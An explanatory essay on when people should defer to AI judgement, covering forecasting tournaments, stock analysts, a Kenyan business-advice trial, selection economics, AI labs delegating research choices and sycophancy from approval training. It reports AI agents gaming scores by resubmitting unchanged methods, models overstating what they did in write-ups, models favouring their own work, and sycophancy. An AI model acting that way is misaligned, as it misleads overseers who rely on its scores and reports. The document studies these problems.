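Gemini's ranking scored .74, the investor's .45 and their combination .67, which implies that the two rankings had a correlation of about .58 with each other. The combination would have beaten Gemini only if that correlation had been below about .29. The investor had read the same summaries as Gemini and had apparently noticed many of the same things, but judged them less accurately. Even with the best possible weights, the investor's ranking would have counted for very little.

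An investor who meets the founders, tries the prototype and calls a former employer would know things that no summary contains. The tournament did not test the effect of this extra knowledge. Its results suggest that people who have only read the same material as the model should be slow to override it. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check makes a good ranking worse.

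### What a few weeks of fundraising can measure

The money pledged to a Kickstarter project reflects how many strangers liked its page enough to pledge, not whether the founders delivered the product, made a profit or were still in business two years later. The ranking also counts money that nobody paid, because Kickstarter collects pledges only when a project reaches its goal, and only 11 of the 30 did. An app for checking animal welfare in food drew $13,172 in pledges towards a $25,000 goal and received nothing, yet it ranks above a loop-pedal app for musicians that met its goal and raised $11,165.

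Early popularity probably has some connection with later success. *PHBench* (2026) studied launches on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products, and found that launch data helped predict which companies would raise a Series A, usually the first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. Some of the strongest signals combined the number of people behind a product with the votes and other attention it received. But a Series A is a proxy for success. It shows that investors liked a company, and they may have liked it partly because it was popular at launch.

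Critics such as Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger make the more fundamental objection that a strategy succeeds when somebody has a new theory of how to create value, which no amount of past data contains. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their test may not measure this kind of judgement. Kickstarter projects have short descriptions and quick results, and they are judged by ordinary consumers, whose tastes are widely covered in the text language models are trained on. This is unlike deciding whether to enter an industry that doesn't exist yet, or whether to buy a rival company, where the outcome depends on how well the buyer runs it afterwards.

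The choice of measure also changes who looks skilled. The managers' pooled judgments ordered the pairs barely better than chance, yet their top five picks raised far more than the best investor's. Two projects, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, drew 69% of all the money, and any top five that included both would capture at least 78% of the best possible total. The managers picked both, while the best investor missed at least one but was better at telling the middling projects from the hopeless ones. A venture fund would prefer the managers' list, because a few very large successes usually provide most of its profit. A bank that lends to small firms gains nothing extra when a borrower becomes a giant and loses money when one fails, so it would prefer the investor's list.

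### Stock analysts whose forecasts fed a machine

People added more in a study of stock analysts, who forecast what a share will be worth in a year. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" from company accounts, industry figures, economic data and the text of company disclosures, but excluded human analysts' forecasts. Their 2022 draft used about 948,000 forecasts by more than 11,000 analysts.

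According to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), the AI was more accurate than the analyst in 54.5% of cases between 2001 and 2018. The researchers then gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. Alpha Architect, an investment firm, reports that this combined model beat the AI alone 54.8% of the time. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The 54.5% and 54.8% figures measure how often one side was closer, not how much closer, so the reduction in extreme errors may matter more to an investor than the small lead.

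The analysts did best with small companies whose shares seldom trade, firms whose value lies more in research or staff than in buildings and machines, and firms in financial trouble. The AI did best where there was a lot of public information to read. Because the analysts could draw on industry contacts and years of following a company, their mistakes would have overlapped less with the AI's than the Kickstarter investor's did. The researchers also had hundreds of thousands of scored forecasts, from which the model could learn how much weight to give an analyst on different kinds of company.

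In this study, a formula set the weight given to each forecast, as Dana and Thomas recommended for clinicians, and no analyst overrode a forecast. The study therefore supports the value of analysts' knowledge, but it can't show whether analysts who saw the AI's forecast would know when to depart from it.

The study allows a rough estimate of how much of the analysts' disadvantage came from predictable bias, such as the optimism of people whose employers want to sell shares. When the researchers used a model to remove such biases, the analysts beat the AI in 46.5% of cases, up from 45.5%, which closes about a fifth of the gap to an even contest. The 2022 draft, which compared share prices where the final paper compared returns, put the proportion due to bias at about 69%, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the method of comparison.

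FactSet, a company that sells financial data, added an AI assistant to its service in December 2023. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares about 47,000 analyst reports from before and after that date, some citing FactSet and others relying on other data services. The FactSet reports came to use 26% more sources of information and 21% more methods of analysis, and more of them appeared within three days of a company's results. On average, their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts.

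The loss was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues also trained a program to forecast earnings from the same reports and company data, and its accuracy did not fall. So the information was probably sound, and busy analysts couldn't weigh all of it properly. (The researchers could see only that a report cited FactSet, and had no record of whether its author had used the assistant.)

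### Advice for shopkeepers in Kenya

Investors can compare an AI's forecast with the price a share eventually reaches, but a shopkeeper who asks how to attract more customers gets a list of ideas, most of which nobody will ever evaluate. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of advice on 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

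The researchers randomly chose 322 of the owners to receive a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4. They had instructed it to give advice that suited Kenya, such as joining an informal savings group rather than seeking venture capital. The other 318 received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. All the owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four over the two months after it began.

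On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to analyze owners separately by whether their businesses had been performing above or below the median. According to the published paper, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a p-value, corrected for multiple tests, of .02 compared with .09 for the gain.

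Stronger and weaker owners asked the adviser about the same number of questions on the same range of subjects, and a program trained to identify an owner's group from either the questions or the answers did no better than guessing. But the owners described making different changes to their businesses. Weaker owners with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than weaker owners without it, 39% of whom mentioned them. The stronger owners described more unusual changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

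A discount could do harm. A trader who buys soap for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each bar. A 10% discount cuts that to 10, so the trader has to sell twice as many bars to make the same profit.

Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners had the judgement to pick the advice that suited them. That fits the evidence, but they inferred it from the owners' descriptions after seeing the results, and other explanations are possible. The stronger owners had more money, and an owner has to pay for a new detergent or a stock of game controllers before it earns anything. Advertising also costs money upfront, and it may bring in customers too late for a two-month trial to record.

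Deferring is also hard to define here. The adviser gave three to five suggestions in reply to each question, and the average owner received about 24 in all. Nobody running a small shop could act on every one, so even an owner who trusted the adviser completely had to choose. The weaker owners would have done better to ignore it, but they might also have avoided much of the damage by following a simple rule, such as never cutting a price without working out the new margin.

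In narrower work, AI has tended to help weaker workers most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which an assistant helped staff answer customers in online chats. The lower performers gained the most. A question about a late parcel has fewer good answers than the question of how to run a shop, and the assistant's draft is more likely to be usable without changes.

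Newer evidence on businesses is consistent with the Kenyan trial but doesn't replicate it. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper, Kim, Kim and Koning showed some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others, with the largest gains among the most successful. However, they were learning from examples rather than taking advice from an AI. A closer replication may come from Kampala, where Anderson (2026) registered a trial, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, that gives entrepreneurs a language model as a mentor on understanding customers and increasing demand.

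Detecting the 10% loss took 640 owners, seven surveys and a control group. An owner has only one shop, and its takings also vary with school holidays, power cuts and the price of maize. An owner could therefore easily lose 10% to bad advice without realizing that the advice was the cause.

### Selection without learning

Competition might still favour good judgement even if no owner learns anything. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever their reasons for acting as they do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still driving. An observer who arrives late might think they planned ahead, though they picked the road by chance.

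Milton Friedman used the same idea in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that firms that behave as if they maximise profit will prosper and grow, and the rest will lose their resources. Similarly, he argued that speculators who push a price away from its true value must on average buy high and sell low, so they should run out of money. If this kind of selection applied to AI advice, it would spread good habits of when to follow the advice and when to override it, without anybody having to understand them.

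Alchian's story also shows the main limits of selection. It can only pick out the best of the roads that people happened to try, and if nobody had taken the road with petrol stations, nobody would have got through. The story also assumes that the petrol stations stay where they are, whereas in chess the best way to use an engine changed within about ten years.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out the conditions more exactly in two papers, published in 1992 and 2006. Imagine traders who repeatedly bet on whether something will happen. Its true chance is q, and a trader believes it is p. For traders who aim at the fastest long-run growth, and who each put aside a fixed share s of their wealth for the next round and spend the rest, survival depends on:

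ln s − [q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets measures how far the trader's belief is from the truth. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Over time, nearly all the wealth goes to whoever has the highest total. If everyone saves at the same rate, that is the trader with the most accurate beliefs, as Friedman expected.

In the more general model, which allows for other attitudes to risk, the result holds only if traders are equally patient, the economy's total wealth stays within bounds, and people can bet in a market on every outcome that matters. The last condition fails badly for new companies. Someone who thinks a private startup is worthless usually has no way to bet against it and can only decline to invest. The optimists then set the price, and a sceptic who turns out to be right earns nothing from it.

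### How many bets it takes

Suppose the conditions do hold, and an event has a true chance of 60%. Ann believes 60%, perhaps because she deferred to a good model. Ben overrode the same model and believes 50%. Each has $100 and bets all of it, dividing it between the outcomes according to their beliefs because that strategy makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Ann puts $60 on yes and $40 on no, and Ben puts $50 on each. The winning side shares the $200.

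If the event happens, Ann gets 60/110 of the pool, or $109, and Ben gets $91. If it doesn't, she gets 40/90 of it, or $89, and he gets $111. Ann's wealth relative to Ben's is therefore multiplied by 1.2 in the first case and by 0.8 in the second, and the same is true in every later round. The average change in the logarithm of that ratio is:

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 ≈ 0.02

For Ann to become ten times as rich as Ben, the logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to his must rise by ln 10, or about 2.30. At 0.0201 per bet, that takes about 114 bets on average. Before then, luck can easily make the difference between them hard to see. After ten bets, Ben is ahead if the event has happened five times or fewer, which has a 37% chance.

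| Number of bets | Chance that Ben is ahead | At one bet per trading day | At one bet per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | Two weeks | Ten years |
| 30 | 29% | Six weeks | A working life |
| 100 | 18% | Five months | A century |
| 250 | 5% | One year | 250 years |

A trader who makes one such bet a day will probably know within a year or two whether overriding the model was a mistake. A founder who makes one large decision a year, such as whether to open a second branch, would retire ahead of a wiser rival more than a quarter of the time. Both face the same competition and differ only in how often they get feedback from it.

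Large mistakes show up much sooner. If Ben believed 30%, Ann would be ten times as rich after about 12 bets. So even at one decision a year, competition can remove people who are badly wrong fairly quickly, while people who are slightly wrong can last for generations. Most questions about when to override a good model probably involve small mistakes, because the person and the model will often differ only a little.

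Venture investing is even less informative, because so much depends on a few results. If 1,000 people had each picked five of the 30 Kickstarter projects at random, about 310 would have held at least one of the two big successes, and about 23 would have held both. Those 23 would have captured at least 78% of the best possible total, far more than the best of the three investors did. They would have found it easy to raise a second fund, and some would no doubt have credited their method, even though they had picked at random.

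### When the wrong people survive

A bettor's survival also depends on how much they spend, so better judgement may not be enough. Suppose Ann spends 5% of her wealth after every bet and Ben spends 2%. Relative to Ben's, Ann's log wealth gains 0.020 per bet from her better judgement, but her higher spending lowers it by ln(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031. Ben ends up with nearly all the money even though he is wrong about the odds.

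Someone with accurate beliefs will also go broke if they stake too much. If Ann could bet on the same event at even odds, staking a fifth of her wealth each time would make it grow fastest. If she staked half, her wealth would grow by half with each win and halve with each loss. Although she would win 60% of the time, her wealth would eventually shrink toward zero, because the average change in its logarithm would be 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about −0.034 per bet.

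De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann gave the best-known case of mistaken traders who prosper in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). Their noise traders underestimate how risky shares are. If shares earn an extra return m over a safe asset and have variance v, an investor who keeps a share w of their wealth in them can expect extra long-run growth of about:

w × m − w² × v / 2

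Take an extra return of 6% a year and a variance of 0.04, which means that returns typically vary by about 20 percentage points from year to year. A careful investor who dislikes risk keeps half their wealth in shares and gains 2.5% a year. Another has exactly the same tastes but thinks the variance is only half as large, and so puts everything into shares. This investor gains 4% a year, and after 50 years will typically be about twice as rich as the careful one. (There are limits. Someone who borrows to hold three times their wealth in shares gains nothing.)

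The careful investor who accepts slower growth in return for less worry has made no mistake. But the market rewards only growth, so it favours someone who misjudged the risk and took on more of it than they would have wanted. Suppose an AI adviser understands both the risk and the client's tastes, and recommends keeping half of the client's money in shares. A client who overconfidently overrides this advice and puts more in shares will probably end up richer than one who defers, so anyone who looked only at their wealth would conclude that the override was wise.

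An earlier paper by the same four economists, from 1990, argued that mistaken traders can make it dangerous to bet against them. If their enthusiasm has pushed a share's price too high, it may push the price higher still next month. One of Friedman's sensible speculators, managing money that clients can withdraw at any time, may have to give up the bet at a loss and go out of business before the price comes down.

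People also stop learning from competition once they all have the same adviser. If Ben adopts the model's 60%, he and Ann will place the same bets, and neither will gain on the other. Csaszar and colleagues expect something like this if good AI forecasts become cheap. They expect the advantage to go to firms that have private information to give the model or can act on its forecasts sooner.

Now suppose that Ann keeps checking the model against her own research, at a yearly cost of 1% of her wealth, while Ben simply follows it. As long as the model stays right, she finds no errors and falls steadily behind Ben, by about 18% over 20 years. If the model goes badly wrong in the twenty-first year, her checking may save her as much as she spent on it. But clients who judged her by results may have moved their money to Ben well before then, and fewer people would be left who knew when to override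 the model.

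## AI laboratories that let models judge research

An investor who pays to check a model's advice can eventually compare it with how the shares performed. An AI laboratory has less evidence to guide its choice of research. Suppose it can fund either a test for whether a model is lying or a study of how training on one task changes a model's behaviour on others. Its researchers may disagree about which matters more, a useful result may take years, and nobody will see what the rejected project would have found. The choice still matters because computing power is scarce. *TastyBench* treats research taste, the ability to pick the right experiment, as a multiplier on computing power, since a laboratory that picks well learns more from each run.

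AI laboratories compete hard, and their models can now propose research projects, rank them and carry them out. If competition can help anyone learn when to defer to a model on open-ended questions, these companies should be among the first to learn it.

### How much the laboratories delegate

So far, people have mostly kept the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and the model, Claude, made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* shows how much of its code-writing the company has delegated, but someone who lets a model write code may still decide what the code is for.

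In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, which would inflate the figure if they overrated their own contribution. The figure also combines tasks that differ in how easily their results can be checked. Timing the code shows whether a model's search for faster code succeeded, but there is no comparable test for its choice of a safety project.

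Another internal test comes closer to research judgement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The Next Web says the aim was to see whether Claude could pick a better step, but it describes the percentages as how often Claude matched the human's judgement. If the percentages are rates of agreement, a model that was always right would be marked down whenever the researcher was wrong.

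OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish research tasks alone. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that people remain central.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and METR's view that AI's help with research probably explains most of the change. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing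 much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. Even if METR is right, a doubling shows only that delegating to AI helps somewhere in the research process. The models may be running more of the experiments that people chose, and may still be poor at choosing experiments themselves.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tests how well models choose between research proposals. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

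Other researchers, who had taken no part in the discussion, agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but its lead could be partly luck. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one reached 60%. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole score, though, because it rose from 48% to 60% as the model had more time to reason, and rose by as much in a harder version of the test.

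Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, for example, scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, so newer models don't seem to automatically agree more with safety researchers.

Some of the models' mistakes look like mistakes by any standard. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has no bearing on quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, that implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

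Readers of the online post about *TASTE* fairly objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a reasoning model can use its thinking time at least as well, but accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is a short time to judge four months of somebody's work.

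### What the experts' agreement establishes

The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Suppose that each pair does have a better proposal, and that two researchers each identify it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the researchers make their errors independently, agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time, which would be impressive. But if they had all picked up the same fashion, and it had nothing to do with which projects succeed, they could agree just as often while being right half the time.

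The two possibilities lead to opposite interpretations of a model's score. If the labels are right 87% of the time, a perfect judge would score 87%, and a model at 60% is far behind. If the labels are right half the time, a perfect judge would score 50%, the same as a coin toss. We can't tell from the 77% figure which possibility is true.

The researchers' low initial agreement offers some reassurance that they weren't just applying a shared stereotype. Before discussion, and counting judgements at every level of confidence, their agreement was 53%, close to chance. The psychologists who read drawings, by contrast, agreed overwhelmingly that odd eyes meant suspicion. The safety researchers' disagreements seem more like the result of noisy judgement or personal differences, which discussion and averaging can help with. However, Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs with a confident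 judge and a wide gap in scores. Those may be the pairs where one proposal really is better, or where a shared fashion is strongest.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models, which a later experiment might settle. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which is not something an experiment would resolve. A laboratory could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by reading more carefully and some by keeping records, but the rest would remain until somebody chose an objective.

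Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, contains many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is steering a body of research. They point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. Physics recovered because experiments kept contradicting the idea. A laboratory that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before contrary evidence appears.

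Safety researchers are better placed than the readers of drawings because they run experiments and often see a favourite technique fail, so the mirror argument applies to them only in part. It is weakest when they judge whether a method will work on the next model and strongest when they judge which problem will turn out to have mattered.

### When somebody can mark the work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models on tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project, and holds them to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.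 On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

They also preferred their own output to better human work. A laboratory that asked a model to choose between its own proposal and a researcher's would have to allow for that. (Epoch wrote the standard and did the marking, so this is expert opinion too, but from people who know what they need the work for.)

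When success is measured by a number, models' results depend a good deal on the human work they are compared with. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated in their write-ups what they had done.

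Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got a much more favourable result. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy, which here means giving up a true answer to please the user. For each one, five AI agents searched the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small model, tried them and read one another's results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

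share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across several benchmarks. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, which made it hard to win by exploiting one test. A separate benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on this benchmark.

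Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers submitted an idea without getting any feedback on how it performed. Owen's models were instead compared with a method that people had already developed and shown to work.

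Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so a laboratory seems to lose little by letting agents decide where to begin when a problem has a good way to score results. People had still chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check.

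Even here, the agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor could catch them because the rules were explicit, but there is no such rule for a proposal that sounds more important than it is.

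### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Laboratories usually say that people supervise the models' work, so it matters what supervision adds. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered general-knowledge questions better than either people or the model alone. The original researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues found that people were more often right after shorter conversations, and most often right when they had not consulted the model at all. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others, though it isn't proof, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes.

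That strategy can produce complementarity without anybody spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share a of the rest, together they score:

team = k + (1 − k) × a

A person who knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses the other 60 gets about 70 right. A model that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question gets 60. If the person answers the 40 they know and the model answers the rest, together they get 40 + 36, or 76, right. The person's answers replace 16 that the model would have gotten wrong.

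Suppose a better model correctly answers all of the 40 questions the person can check and 90% of the other 60. It scores 94 alone, and the team also scores 94. The person can still confirm 40 answers, and may feel that the checking is going well. But all six errors are in questions where the person defers to the model, so the person would miss them even if they were deliberate.

Checking with outside help may not be enough either. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their final answers were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether they also had research tips from GPT-4. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every GPT-4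 answer.

Participants' own research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. The participants were lay people using simple methods on an old model, and a senior researcher reviewing work in their own field should do better. But a research director who can spot a bad statistical test may have no idea whether the project will matter in three years, and may approve it because the statistics were fine.

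### What rivals and customers can see

A laboratory can do more research if it checks less of it. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though this excludes the cost of the computers on which the agents train their models. Researchers evidently value the agents' help. In an OpenAI survey, respondents said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

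Suppose two laboratories have the same budget. In the first, senior researchers review every proposal, and the laboratory completes 10 projects a month, of which 6 are sound. The second lets a model choose the projects and completes 30 a month, of which 12 are sound. If a benchmark can separate the sound results from the rest, the second laboratory discards the other 18 and has twice as many sound results as the first. In that case, deferring to the model was the right decision, and competition rewards the second laboratory for producing more good research.

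If nobody can tell the right results from the wrong ones, the second laboratory acts on 30 results, most of which are wrong. This could easily happen with evidence that a model is safe. The laboratory may still win, because customers and investors see how capable its models are and how soon they come out. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research on capabilities usually has quick, measurable results and research on alignment often doesn't. A laboratory could therefore become very good at knowing when to trust its models about capabilities, and then trust them in the same way about alignment, where that trust hasn't been justified.

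Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, described a broader version of this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a system to persuade somebody than to help them find out what is true, and the gap widens as systems get better at trial and error. In Christiano's account, people notice the failures and correct the measures for a while, but the systems eventually become too complicated for them to do this unaided.

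Bowkis and colleagues apply a similar idea to research. If a model is trained to produce outputs that reviewers approve, the errors that remain will be mostly those that reviewers miss. Suppose 100 reports contain 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 47 errors and miss 13. After training, the obvious errors are gone and there are 15 subtle ones, of which reviewers catch three and miss 12. Because reviewers now find so few errors, a manager might well conclude that they are no longer worth their salaries, even though almost as many errors get through as before.

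In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's account, arguing that people have always hired agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and doctors. He added that economists' models of such relationships generally assume perfectly rational agents and do not show that cleverer agents do more damage. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that these models rarely include an employer who is much less capable than the agent and unaware of what it might do, so they provide little evidence either way. Hanson's comparison is still useful because it points to checks on human experts, such as a patient's option to see a second doctor or the risk that a bad lawyer will lose a licence. A laboratory whose models all come from the same training has fewer independent opinions, a problem that resembles algorithmic monoculture in hiring.

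In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that companies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, that need weakens, and organisations that keep people in charge despite the disadvantage lose to those that don't. This can happen without any AI seizing power. In a laboratory, researchers who think a project is unsafe have some influence because the project needs researchers. If a model can do their work, the company can continue without them, even if their objection is right.

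Critics reply that people would notice. Shareholders and voters would still have their formal powers, and if AI systems were trustworthy, people could ask them where things were heading and how to stop it. That would help a good deal if people didn't know what was happening, but less if a laboratory knew it was deferring too much and would fall behind its rivals if it stopped. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as believing that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, which suggests that the company doesn't expect to achieve much by slowing down on its own. The critics also assume that AI systems would give sound advice on the kind of question where nobody has yet found a way to check the answers.

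### Telling good judgement from pressure

More delegation is what we would expect if laboratories were learning where their models deserve trust, and also if they were cutting checks to keep up. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% fits either explanation. Other observations would separate them better:

| Observation | If competition selects for good judgement | If competition rewards speed and cost |
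|---|---|---|
| Which decisions laboratories delegate | Mainly those where models have tested well | Also those where nobody has tested them |
| Response to a bad test of a model's judgement | People take decisions back | Delegation keeps growing |
| Overrides | Somebody scores them, and people who override well gain influence | Nobody scores them, and people who override often look slow |
| Effect of an agreement among rivals to slow down | Little change in who decides | People resume checks they had dropped |

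Some of the present evidence suggests that laboratories are using judgement about what to delegate. People have kept most of the planning, where models have tested badly, and handed over much of the coding, where results are easier to check. But laboratories could also be delegating each kind of work as soon as a model can do it passably. It will be easier to distinguish these explanations when models can produce research plans that look good to a busy director but still do no better than chance on tests like Baig and colleagues'.

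A laboratory could test its researchers' decisions to override a model's choice of experiment by sometimes running both versions and having people who don't know which is which judge the results. About 200 such pairs would give it a good chance of distinguishing researchers whose overrides are right 60% of the time from those whose overrides are right half the time. This takes little compute if each experiment runs for half an hour on one machine. To test choices between whole lines of research, the laboratory would have to fund 200 projects that somebody had wanted to reject and wait years for the results, by which time it would be using a different model.

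## People who ask chatbots how to live and what is right

An AI laboratory could in principle fund some of the projects it wanted to reject and see how they turned out, but a woman deciding whether to give up a job abroad to look after her father can't try both choices. She can still ask a chatbot, as many people do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health, work, relationships or money.

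Her question has three parts. The first is what will happen, such as how long her father will need help and whether she would get another chance at the post. The second is what she wants, such as whether she would miss the work more than she would miss him. The third is what is worth wanting, which includes how much a daughter owes her father. People usually ask all three at once ("Should I go?"), and one reply usually covers them all.

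She has the most reason to defer to the chatbot about what will happen, as far as its record on similar forecasts supports doing so. She has evidence about what she wants that the chatbot lacks, but people misjudge what will make them happy, and a chatbot could ask her useful questions or describe how others felt after a similar move. She will also get some feedback about what she wants, but it will come late and cover only the life she chose. No later event would prove that advice about what is worth wanting was right, because she may go and be happy and still have wronged her father.

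Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is harder to detect, and may matter more, in life choices and ethical judgements than in medicine or programming.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. One cause is a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and the company then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores from that model.

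*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that comparing replies itself introduces sycophancy, because a reply that agrees with the user tends to seem better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's own rating data that supports this. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and training for a high score sometimes made replies less truthful.

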